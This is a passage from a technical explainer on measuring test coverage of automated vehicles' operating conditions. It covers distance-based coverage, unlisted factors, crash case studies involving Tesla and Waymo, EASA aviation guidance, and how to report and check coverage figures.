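| 20 | about 4.3 × 10^13 | about 1.2 × 10^19 |

The minimum is too low because it assumes that the balls neither overlap nor extend beyond the cube, and they must do both to leave no gaps. The last column gives the number of points in the smallest regular grid of midpoints, with the same number on every axis, that has a dispersion of 0.25 or less. The best possible arrangement has a number of points between the values in the two columns.

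A fixed radius becomes stricter as attributes are added. Two conditions that differ by 0.1 in each of three attributes are 0.17 apart, but two that differ by 0.1 in each of ten are 0.32 apart. The team could instead measure distance by the largest single difference, which would be 0.1 in both cases. Each ball then becomes a cube with sides of 0.5, and 8 tests are enough for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. This is the same as dividing every attribute into two bins and testing the middle of each cell, so the number of tests still doubles with every added attribute.

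### Scaling the attributes

To measure the distance between two operating conditions, a team first has to decide how many millimetres of rain per hour equal one kilometre per hour of speed. Suppose an untested condition differs from run A only by 30 km/h of speed and from run B only by 10 mm/h of rain. In these units, run B is nearer, at 10 against 30. If the team records speed in metres per second, the difference from run A becomes 8.3 and run A is nearer, even though the car and its tests are the same.

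Rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units, but it assumes that going from dry weather to 20 mm/h of rain matters as much as going from standstill to 120 km/h. It also makes distance depend on the limits of the ODD. If the team raises the upper rain limit from 20 to 50 mm/h, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to 12.5 mm/h instead of 5, so each existing run represents a wider range of rain.

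Christensen and colleagues show that a fixed length can matter a lot even after rescaling. On a simple artificial domain, regions built with fixed kernel settings had overlap scores between 0.19 and 0.29, while those built with widths based on the spacing of the data scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Their method gives the same answer in any units, but the answer still depends on how the attributes compare with each other after rescaling.

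The best scale would reflect how strongly each attribute affects the car. If the team knew the Lipschitz constant for each attribute, it could multiply each difference by the constant for that attribute and express every distance in metres of safety margin. Teams rarely know these constants.

Changing units doesn't affect the convex hull or discrepancy, because it rescales the tests and the domain together. But both depend on which quantity the team measures. For example, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the team uses it instead of speed, a run at 60 km/h moves from the middle of the range to a quarter of the way along it.

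Some attributes don't fit on a straight scale. Headings of 1 and 359 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but ordinary rescaling puts them at opposite ends. *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* deals with a space in which every range wraps around like this. Categories such as road type have no natural distance between them. If the team decides that a motorway and a city street are a full unit apart, a ball of radius 0.25 never reaches from one to the other. The team is then calculating coverage separately for each road type, which amounts to binning that attribute.

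### Finding gaps and placing tests

These measures are more useful for deciding what to test next than for reporting a percentage. In the running example, the first six runs have a dispersion of 0.80, and one of the two worst-placed conditions is driving at 120 km/h on a dry road with the sun on the horizon. An engineer had to read the table of runs to notice that none combined a low sun with motorway speed, but a program that searches for the worst-placed condition would find this gap directly. An engineer still has to check the results, because the other condition, a stationary car in dry weather with the sun at 60 degrees, is probably harmless, and the worst-placed condition may also be one that can't occur.

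The simplest way to use this is to run the next test at the least-covered condition, recalculate and repeat. With many attributes, the early tests tend to fall at the corners of the domain, and a domain with ten attributes has 1,024 corners.

Muniraju and colleagues instead choose points at random but keep them at least a minimum distance apart. They call this distance the coverage radius, although it measures the gap between tests and doesn't guarantee that every condition is near one. Their method kept points about 25% to 40% further apart than a standard version of the same idea. When they used it to choose settings for training machine-learning models, they found better settings than with several other ways of spreading points, including low-discrepancy sequences. They didn't test vehicles, so a team would have to check whether the method is also better at finding failures.

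Geometric measures can also compare two test sets of the same size, if both are scaled the same way. The choice of radius *r* can determine which set scores higher, so the team should plot the share of the domain within *r* of a test against *r*, much as it would recompute a grid at several resolutions.

An example from Noonan and Zhigljavsky shows why the whole curve matters. They compare two regular arrangements of points in ten dimensions, one with twice as many points as the other. Rescaled to a cube with sides of 1, their results are:

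| Points | Radius that covers 99.9% of the cube | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 1,024 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

To compare sets of different sizes, they multiply each radius by *n*^(1/*d*). After this correction, the smaller set is slightly better at covering 99.9% of the cube but clearly worse at covering all of it. The conditions furthest from its points are corners, where each of the ten attributes is at one end of its range. A team that looked only at the 99.9% figure would choose the smaller set, even though it leaves some of the most extreme combinations furthest from any test.

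Careful placement helps less as the list of attributes grows. Muniraju and colleagues expect their method's advantage over the standard version to disappear with tens of dimensions, unless the number of points grows exponentially. They say even a million points cover such a space poorly unless only a few dimensions affect the result. In their field, the number of dimensions that matter is often between three and six. If the same is true of a car, the team would gain more from finding out which attributes matter than from spreading its tests more evenly over all the attributes.

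## Conditions missing from the list

A team can vary its listed attributes to find out which ones matter, but it can't vary a condition nobody thought of. Every coverage measure described so far, with or without bins, uses only the recorded values of the listed attributes, so a condition that affects the system but isn't on the list can't change the coverage result.

Suppose a stone chip in the windscreen, in front of the camera, sometimes stops the car from detecting obstacles. In the running example, two teams each make 144 runs, one in every cell, and both use the same values of rain, sun elevation and speed. The first team uses only new cars, while the second uses cars with chipped windscreens in half of its runs. Both teams report 144 of 144 cells and 84 of 84 pairs, and their convex hulls and dispersion are also identical. Narrower bins wouldn't separate the two sets of runs, because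 each run in one set has the same rain, sun elevation and speed as a run in the other.

### What the tests miss

Assume that chipped windscreens occur in 2% of the car's real driving and in none of the first team's tests. The car fails in 0.1% of drives without a chip and 20% of drives with one. The tests then show a failure rate of about 0.1%, but the rate in operation is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.498%

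The car fails about five times as often as the tests suggested, and chipped windscreens account for 80% of the failures.

More tests in new cars only make the team more confident in the wrong failure rate. After 100,000 tests, the team would expect about 100 failures and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.08% to 0.12%, but the true rate is about four times the upper end. Weighting the results by exposure doesn't help either, because the pass rate in every cell still comes from cars without a chip.

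In general, if a factor occurs in a share *q* of operation, and the failure rate is *f*₀ without it and *f*₁ with it, then

failure rate in operation = (1 − *q*) × *f*₀ + *q* × *f*₁

Since *f*₁ can't exceed 100%, a factor that occurs in 2% of driving can raise the overall rate to at most 2.1% in this example. A team can calculate this limit only if it knows how often the factor occurs, so it can't do so for factors it hasn't thought of.

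### Why learning can lower the percentage

Suppose the first team hears about the chips and adds the windscreen to its list as an attribute with two bins, clear and chipped. The number of cells doubles to 288. The team has filled 144 of them, so its full-combination coverage falls from 100% to 50%, even though it now knows the cause of most of its failures. Three such discoveries would lower the coverage to 12.5%.

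Pair coverage falls less, to 86%. The new attribute adds 32 pairs to the original 84, and the existing runs cover the 16 new pairs that include a clear windscreen, for a total of 100 out of 116. Repeating the six runs from the start of the running example with a chipped windscreen would cover the other 16. If each of those runs has a 20% chance of failing, the team has a 74% chance of seeing at least one failure.

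A manager who rewards a high percentage therefore gives engineers a reason not to look for new factors. But a falling figure isn't always a sign of progress. Adding an attribute for whether the radio is on would also cut coverage to 50%, without teaching anyone anything about the car. A team should show the figures for the old and new lists side by side and explain why it added the attribute.

It may also be able to recover some of the loss without new tests. If it kept photographs of its cars or the raw camera images, it can check whether any of the old runs had a chip.

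### Real driving and simulation

Unlisted factors appear in a random sample of real drives about as often as they occur in normal operation. In 500 drives by randomly chosen customer cars, the team should expect about ten with a chipped windscreen and two failures among those ten. The team needs about 750 drives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a car with a chipped windscreen.

The sample has to include everything that varies in operation, not just the roads and weather. If the team drives its own new cars on public roads, it will encounter real rain and traffic, but the cars won't have stone chips. A test fleet that drives only in Arizona is unlikely to encounter road salt.

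Random sampling also finds rare factors slowly. A factor that occurs in 1 drive in 100,000 and causes failure in 20% of those drives produces a failure in 1 drive in 500,000. The team would need about 1.5 million drives for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure.

A simulation can reveal only the effects of conditions its developers modelled. If the simulated windscreen can't have a chip, no simulated drive will include one. Simulations can still reveal conditions missing from the coverage list, because the model usually contains more than the list does. A simulator that draws realistic shadows might show that the car brakes for the shadow of a bridge, even if nobody listed shadows as an attribute.

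A sensible plan combines simulation and track tests with a random sample of real drives. The tests can supply data for the rare bins on the list, and the sample can show how far the failure rate in operation differs from the rate predicted from the tests.

### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on drove under a trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. NIST describes the crash as a combination of four factors: the truck's white color, its height, its angle, and a brightly lit sky. On that description, the crash came from an untested combination, and the remedy is to test combinations of four conditions.

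Two US agencies investigated the crash, and their reports suggest a simpler cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla hadn't designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their automatic emergency braking. None said that their systems up to model year 2016 were meant to brake for crossing vehicles.

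NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the Tesla would have struggled with any crossing truck. The car braked automatically only if the camera and radar agreed. The camera's software was trained on a large set of images of the rear of vehicles, so it didn't classify the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar searched for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

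The industry already knew about this weakness. A research project sponsored by NHTSA had developed tests for crossing vehicles by 2011, but did not validate them because no system could respond reliably. After the crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes with an artificial target vehicle, and neither car responded effectively when the target crossed its path, even without a white truck against a bright sky.

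A second crash also weakens the four-factor explanation. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so the sky wasn't brightly lit. Tesla told investigators that the car's vision system hadn't tracked the truck consistently and that the camera and radar never agreed on an object.

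The Model 3 was a newer car, so its crash doesn't rule out the sky as a factor in the 2016 crash. A witness at Williston said that sun glare wasn't a problem, but a pale trailer can be hard to see against a bright sky even without glare. The sky and the colour of the truck may have contributed, but the evidence doesn't show that they were necessary for the failure.

Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, which placed the Williston road outside the operational design domain (ODD). Crossing traffic was neither an unlisted factor nor an untested combination. However, the software let drivers switch the function on anywhere with adequate lane markings. The road around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles.

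Full coverage of the ODD wouldn't have required any tests with crossing traffic. In another investigation, Tesla argued that ODD limits don't apply to driver assistance of this kind, because the driver decides where to use it and must stay attentive. The NTSB disagreed and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. If drivers can use a system outside its ODD, a coverage figure for the ODD leaves out any driving they do there.

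The crash also shows how coarse bins can hide a gap in training data. A developer who counted "vehicle ahead" as one bin could fill it with thousands of rear views. Separate bins for the rear, front and side of a vehicle would have shown the gap, even without counting combinations.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

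Dark traffic lights were on Waymo's list of conditions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day during a large power cut. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

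A car can handle a dark junction correctly in every test and still get stuck when many others need help. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. With 15 requests a minute, the workers keep up. With 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach a worker. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's account doesn't give the real ones.)

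A coverage grid for a single car describes the road around that car, so it would normally have no attribute for the number of cars waiting for help from remote staff. A car in a small power cut and a car in a citywide one would then fall in the same cell, and the load on remote staff would be an unlisted factor. If Waymo's engineers did list power cuts by size, their bins were too coarse, because the procedure worked in small power cuts and failed in a large one. Waymo hasn't published its list of conditions, which would show whether it included the size of a power cut.

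In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable, and says he and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that accounts for overwhelmed remote assistants. He also points out that some of the stopped taxis blocked others, which no test of a single car could show.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings shows that its cars often coped with dark traffic lights, but it isn't a success rate. To give one, Waymo would have to report how many cars arrived at a dark junction and how many of them waited too long. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

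### A flooded road

A 2026 Waymo recall is closer to a problem of coarse bins than a missing condition. On 20 April, an empty taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. On faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow the car without stopping it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

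Waymo therefore had some response to standing water, but slowing down is right only when the water is shallow enough to cross. If a single bin contains both passable and impassable water, a test run through a puddle fills it. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the company described the problem as "untraversable flooded lanes specific to higher-speed roadways", which suggests that road speed mattered as well as depth. If passable and impassable water had been in separate bins, pair coverage would have required a test of impassable water on a fast road.

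Coarse bins are the most likely explanation, but Waymo may have run such a test and misjudged the result. As an interim remedy, it restricted where and when its cars drive in bad weather. This protects passengers immediately, but it also removes difficult conditions from the ODD, which makes the ODD easier to cover.

### Different results in the same cell

A team can look for unlisted factors in its own test results. If the car's runs in the same cell have different outcomes, the cause may be variation within a bin, chance or an unlisted factor. Repeating the runs with exactly the same listed values rules out variation within a bin.

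To separate the other two, the team can check whether the failures share something it didn't list, such as the car, the day or the test site. Suppose it makes 200 runs in one cell, 20 with each of ten cars, and all four failures occur in the same car. If every run had the same chance of failing, this would happen about one time in 1,300. The team should then inspect that car and may find the chip in the windscreen. If the team checks many groupings, however, some will look suspicious by chance, so it should confirm the pattern with new runs.

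This method needs several runs in a cell, while many coverage counts require only one. The factor also has to vary among those runs. If all the test cars are new, or all have the same chip, the team can't see the effect of age or chip type in the results.

A recent NHTSA inquiry shows why the successes matter as well as the failures. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix.

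If the taxis stop for most school buses but pass others, the condition "stopped school bus with its lights flashing" is too broad, and something else affects the outcome, perhaps the angle of the bus or a vehicle in front of it. Investigators would need to compare the incidents with cases in which the taxis stopped correctly, which incident reports leave out. They would also need to know how much the taxis drove before and after the fix, because the later period covers almost a year.

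### Field logs

Once a system is in use, its developers can review crashes, near misses and sudden braking, and check whether the listed attributes explain each event. Requests for remote help are a particularly good source of evidence about missing conditions, because the software sends them when its confidence is low. The NTSB noted in its Williston report that recorded data could help engineers understand situations that the original designs may not have accounted for.

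A log may contain nothing about the factor that matters. In the Williston crash, the Tesla recorded no warning, no automatic braking and no other sign that it had detected an object. If Tesla had saved only drives in which the system reacted to something, it would have had no record of similar near misses. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of ordinary driving, along with information from outside the car, such as police reports and complaints.

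Field logs can also be hard to access. Only Tesla could retrieve the data from the car at Williston, so the NTSB recommended common data requirements that would let investigators read such records themselves. A more basic drawback is that field logs provide evidence only after the public has been exposed to the hazard.

### Checking against published lists

A team can use a published taxonomy, meaning an organised list of operating conditions, to find conditions it has forgotten. The team records whether each entry is an attribute in the tests, excluded from the ODD or irrelevant, and gives a reason. ASAM similarly recommends that developers place every attribute of their chosen taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD.

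The result is complete only relative to that taxonomy. ASAM cites the British specification PAS 1883, which states that a list of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive. ASAM therefore treats completeness as relative to a reference and wants its ODD language to let users add to the underlying list.

A taxonomy also reflects what it was meant to describe. ASAM describes an ODD mainly in terms of roads, environmental conditions, the vehicle's speed and the types of traffic around it. A team could go through all of these and still miss a queue for remote help. Comparing several lists is worthwhile if they come from different sources, such as accident investigators, maintenance staff and remote operators. If all the lists come from the same standard, their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

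### How much driving a catalogue describes

A team can compare its list with recorded driving instead of with another list. In their study of motorway recordings, de Gelder and colleagues distinguish two types of coverage. Type I measures whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and their tag count, which reached 100%, was of this type. Type II measures whether the scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the driving data, and it can reveal parts of the data that the catalogue doesn't describe.

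The simplest Type II measure uses time:

time-based coverage = moments that belong to at least one scenario ÷ all moments in the data

They applied it to the same highD recordings, treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. Their ten scenario categories described about 75% of the moments. In the other 25%, no surrounding vehicle fitted any category, or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle in front would have raised coverage to 100%.

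That addition is reasonable, but it shows how easily broad categories can raise the figure. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough to reach 100%. The figure also rises when software detects scenarios that didn't occur, and falls when it misses ones that did.

A measure based on other road users is harder to satisfy with broad categories. It is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. For vehicles in the same lane and up to 10 metres ahead, the share was 100%. It fell when the researchers looked further ahead, because in a traffic jam the longer range can also include the vehicle beyond the one in front. It fell much more when they included neighbouring lanes and the area behind the car. Only one of the ten categories had a main vehicle that could stay behind the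 car throughout, and none included a vehicle two lanes away. An engineer can use such gaps to add categories, such as one for a fast vehicle approaching from behind.

Raising one type of coverage can lower the other. To describe more of the data, a team may have to add rare categories. It then has few examples of each, so its Type I coverage falls, as the first team's did when it added the windscreen.

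Type II coverage can't detect a factor that the data don't contain. The highD drone recordings gave vehicle paths, so they would show a sudden lane change but not a chipped windscreen. De Gelder and colleagues warn that coverage can be high even when important information, such as a vehicle's path, is missing from the data.

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) used a related method to look for undescribed situations in training data. They converted recordings from Boston and Singapore into about 250,000 snapshots, each a network of lanes, crossings and road users. They searched each snapshot for nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or having a vehicle ahead, and labelled it "unknown" if none matched. They also counted how often each combination of patterns occurred, aiming to let a car recognise when it had too little training for its situation.

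The method labels a situation "unknown" only if it matches none of the patterns. If a car follows another vehicle into a flood, the snapshot matches "vehicle ahead", so the method labels it known even though the network has no entry for water.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team can also estimate how often it will meet a type of situation that it hasn't yet recorded. Roßberg and colleagues assumed a probability for an unrecorded category when they calculated how much data they needed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, calculates such a probability from the data:

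chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If a team records 10,000 situations and 30 types occur exactly once, it can estimate that about 0.3% (30 ÷ 10,000) of further observations will at first be of types it hasn't seen.

To see why this works, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of type *i* and *N* the number of observations. The team misses type *i* completely with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*, so the expected total probability of all the unseen types is

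Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*

The team sees type *i* exactly once with probability *N* × *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by *N* gives

Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N* − 1)

The exponents in the two sums differ only by one, so the sums are almost equal when *N* is large. The team can therefore use the number of types it has seen once to estimate the total probability of those it has never seen.

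The estimate has a margin of error, because a count of 30 rare types could easily have been 20 or 40, which would give 0.2% or 0.4%. The estimate also doesn't measure how many unseen types there are or how dangerous they are. A total of 0.3% could be 30 types that each occur once in 10,000 observations, or 3,000 types that each occur once in a million.

The observations have to be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. If the team cuts one unusual drive into five clips, a type encountered only once is counted five times, and the estimate is too low. If the team moves the car to another city, the old count may be of little use for predicting what the car will encounter there.

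The definition of a "type" matters as much as the width of a bin. If the team describes each drive so precisely that no two are alike, the estimated chance of encountering a new type is 100%. If it uses broad types, the estimate can fall to zero. Suppose the team records 10,000 drives by customer cars and sorts them only into the 144 cells of rain, sun elevation and speed. If every cell contains at least two drives, no type occurs exactly once, and the estimate is 0%. It would be 0% even if about 200 of those drives took place with a chipped windscreen, because the team did not treat them as a different type.

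## Reporting a coverage figure and checking someone else's

A developer who has chosen conditions and divided them into bins still has to convince a regulator or customer that those choices were reasonable. Official guidance is of limited help because it calls for coverage without specifying how finely to divide the conditions.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA sets objectives for the applicant (the company that wants approval) and, under many of them, lists "anticipated means of compliance", or ways to meet the objective. The table shows where coverage appears in these objectives and means of compliance.

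| Passage | What EASA asks for | What the applicant has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Means of compliance DM-07-1 | A review of completeness, for example by dividing the input space into hypercubes and counting the data points in each | The number of bins and the required count |
| Means of compliance DM-07-2 | A check that the data follow the right distribution and come from independent sampling | The distribution and the statistical test |
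| Objective DM-08 | Confirmation that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate | The "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness |
| Objective LM-16 | Confirmation that verification of the trained model is complete | What counts as covering a pair |

Coverage appears in the means of compliance for the two objectives, not in the objectives themselves. For DM-08, the means include "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". For LM-16, they include an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

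None of these passages contains a bin width or a pass mark. EASA says the number of subdivisions should follow from "the granularity required for the associated operating parameter", but it doesn't say how to determine it. It expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

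The phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" can be read in at least two ways. The running example has three pairs of parameters (rain and sun, rain and speed, and sun and speed), so a lenient reader might accept three charts, each showing performance against two parameters. A stricter reader would want results for all 84 pairs of bins, which takes at least 36 runs.

Covering each of the 36 pairs of sun and speed bins with one run provides little evidence about performance. To be 95% confident that the failure rate in a pair is below 5%, the team needs 59 independent runs in that pair without a failure, or 2,124 runs across all 36 pairs. An applicant who reports "all pairs covered" should therefore state how many runs each pair contains.

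EASA also wants applicants to consider the completeness of the training, validation and test data separately. A high pooled figure can hide low coverage in the test set. Suppose a team has 600 independent data points, each equally likely to fall in any of the 144 cells, and uses 420 for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing. Expected coverage is 98% for the pooled data but only 47% for the test set. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the team would have to build a new one and measure its coverage again.

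EASA had hoped for more precise methods from MLEAP, a research project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The project's report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The researchers tried existing methods on tables of numbers, images and speech, but found it difficult to measure either property directly. No method was sufficient by itself, and all needed careful expert analysis. The report doesn't commit EASA to anything, but it makes a universal pass mark seem unlikely soon.

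### Where the rules stand

The Concept Paper is guidance, not law. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's responses were still pending.

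A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to the rules for individual parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026, and in September AVweb still described it as a future step.

In June, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, the Concept Paper, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems. Like the first proposal for rules, it is a draft, and EASA invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

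EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that it will build on Issue 02. An applicant can therefore use Issue 02's wording on coverage as a guide to what the rules may require, though EASA could still change it. The terms also list general "acceptable means of compliance" as a separate task, which would be a natural place for any numerical limits.

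For now, EASA's advice to other authorities is qualitative. In a September 2026 paper, EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". An applicant could answer yes with almost any set of bins, so an authority would also need to ask what the bins are.

### Checking a whole region at once

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that software meets a requirement. Unlike a test, a proof can apply to every point in a region of a network's inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 collaboration with Collins Aerospace that explored these methods. The partners used formal methods and statistical techniques on a neural network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They assessed the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness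 and intended behaviour.

One common way to check a region is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit in a network takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and calculates

output = max(0, 2*x* − *y*)

If *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 4. If the output is required to stay below 5, the calculation proves that it does throughout the region. A test at the midpoint would give an output of 2.5 and leave every other point untested.

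Ranges can also be too wide. Suppose a later step subtracts *x* from itself. The answer is always 0, but a tool that treats the two copies as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows the result for each half to between −0.5 and 0.5. In a large network, such errors can accumulate until the tool can't confirm a requirement that the network does meet. Splitting the region further helps, but the number of parts grows with the number of inputs, as the number of cells does.

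EASA lists applying formal methods to larger models as one of the project's open problems. The ForMuLA report doesn't recommend specific methods or tools and, as Stefani and colleagues noted, it doesn't say how finely to divide the ODD. For a camera, engineers would also have to relate pixel values to conditions such as sun elevation.

### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standards mentioned earlier give more help with listing conditions than with deciding how thoroughly to test them. Even ISO/PAS 8800, which requires well-defined coverage, doesn't specify bin widths.

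A team that fell short of a required coverage percentage could raise its figure by merging bins. A regulator who wants a pass mark would therefore also have to specify the attributes, the bin edges and the required number of tests. That may be feasible for one narrow function, such as cruise control on motorways. It seems less likely that one grid could suit every automated vehicle, since a bin width that suits a camera may not suit a lidar.

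### What a usable report contains

Until an authority fixes the grid, the developer has to publish enough detail for a reader to rebuild the percentage and judge the choices behind it:

- Each attribute, its unit, its range and the source of its limits. For rain, this includes the area and period behind each measurement.
- The bin edges, with reasons. "Equal steps, because we had no better information" is an acceptable reason if it's true.
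- The unit counted, such as runs, drives or video frames, and whether it comes from simulation, a test track or public roads.
- The number of units required in each cell, and what makes two of them separate pieces of evidence.
- The order of combinations, such as single bins, pairs or full cells.
- Every excluded combination, with the reason and the number of cells removed.
- The number of filled and required cells at several bin widths.
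- A list of the gaps, specific enough for an engineer to plan the missing tests.
- The pass criterion, and pass rates for separate conditions as well as overall.

The report should also include the software version, because a pass rate may not apply to the next version. It should include the date the team finalized the bins, which shows whether the team could have adjusted them to suit the results.

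A coverage report should state how many cells contain only generated data. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), an article from the self-driving company Nuro, shows a scene that software generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. This is a sensible use of simulation, because some conditions are hard to find on the road. But a generated scene counts toward coverage as much as a recorded one, even though it may not match what a camera would record in the real conditions.

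### A statement for the running example

Suppose the team has now made 268 track runs. Its statement might read as follows.

> The team tested software version 4.2 with three cars on a closed track between March and August. The ODD is daytime driving at 0 to 120 km/h in rain of 0 to 20 mm/h, with the sun 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon. Before the first run, the team divided rain into 4 equal bins, sun elevation into 6 and speed into 6, which makes 144 cells. It chose equal widths because it didn't know where the car's behaviour changes. The lowest rain bin includes dry roads, so the team made one dry run and one wet run in each of its cells that it tested. Each run counts once, in the cell that matches the conditions when a stationary obstacle came into view. A cell counts as covered if it has two runs on different days. Where a cell has two runs, the sun was in a different half of the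 bin each time. The tests covered 128 of 144 cells (88.9%), and the team excluded no cells. If one run per cell were enough, coverage would be 140 of 144 cells (97.2%), 83 of 84 pairs of bins (98.8%), 18 of 18 cells at double the bin width (100%) and 268 of 1,152 cells at half the bin width (23.3%). Four cells are empty because the track's long straight closes at dawn and dusk, so no run combined a sun below 10 degrees with a speed of 100 km/h or more. Another 12 cells, with rain of 15 mm/h or more and the sun at 40 degrees or higher, have only one run each because the rain machine broke down. The car passed a run if it stopped at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. It passed 259 of 268 runs (96.6%), including 34 of 40 with the sun below 10 degrees (85.0%) and 225 of 228 with a higher sun (98.7%). All three cars had new windscreens, and the team didn't deliberately vary their heading relative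 to the sun.

A reader can learn more from the gaps and the pass rates together than from the 88.9% coverage figure. The car failed 15% of its runs with a low sun, and the team never tested a low sun at the highest speeds, where braking distances are longest. Those four empty cells are only 2.8% of the grid, but an engineer would most expect failures there.

The team could also solve this problem by changing the car. If the software limited the speed to below 100 km/h whenever the sun was below 10 degrees, the four cells would no longer be part of the ODD, and coverage would rise to 128 of 140 cells, or 91.4%. Removing the cells would then be legitimate, because the software would keep the car out of those conditions. A limit stated only in the manual, like Tesla's, wouldn't be enough.

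The last line of the statement also matters, because a customer whose car has a chipped windscreen can learn from it that the tests didn't include one, even though the windscreen isn't a listed attribute. A team can list the factors it noticed it was holding constant, even if it can't list them all.

### Checking a published figure

When a developer publishes a percentage without this much detail, a reader can still learn a lot from arithmetic. For example, Gladisch and colleagues measured pair coverage for two public sets of street images. They reported 89.8% for the Cityscapes training images and 96.4% for AEV, which suggests that AEV has more varied combinations.

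A reader can first recalculate the denominator. The 34 Cityscapes labels form 34 × 33 ÷ 2 = 561 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of present and absent. That makes 2,244 combinations, which matches the published total.

A coverage of 89.8% means that about 229 of the 2,244 combinations never appear. Some are missing because certain labels never change, such as the one for the recording car. If a label is present in every image, every combination that needs it to be absent is missing. One such label leads to two missing combinations with each of the other 33 labels, or 66 in total. Two unchanging labels have three missing combinations with each other, because only one of their four combinations appears.

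If *c* labels never change, they account for

2*c*(34 − *c*) + 3*c*(*c* − 1)/2

missing combinations. With *c* = 4 this gives 258, which is more than the 229 that are missing, so at most three labels can be constant. The table shows what the coverage would be if the researchers had left those labels out.

| Constant labels left out | Combinations still required | Still missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
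| 0 | 2,244 | about 229 | 89.8% |
| 1 | 2,112 | about 163 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 1,984 | about 98 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 1,860 | about 34 | 98.2% |

The same reasoning rules out constant labels in AEV. Its 38 labels form 703 pairs, of which 602 have all four combinations and 101 lack at least one. Coverage of 96.4% of the 2,812 combinations leaves between 100 and 102 gaps, so nearly all of the incomplete pairs must lack exactly one combination. A constant label would leave two gaps in each of its 37 pairs, and the other 64 incomplete pairs would add at least one each, bringing the total to at least 138.

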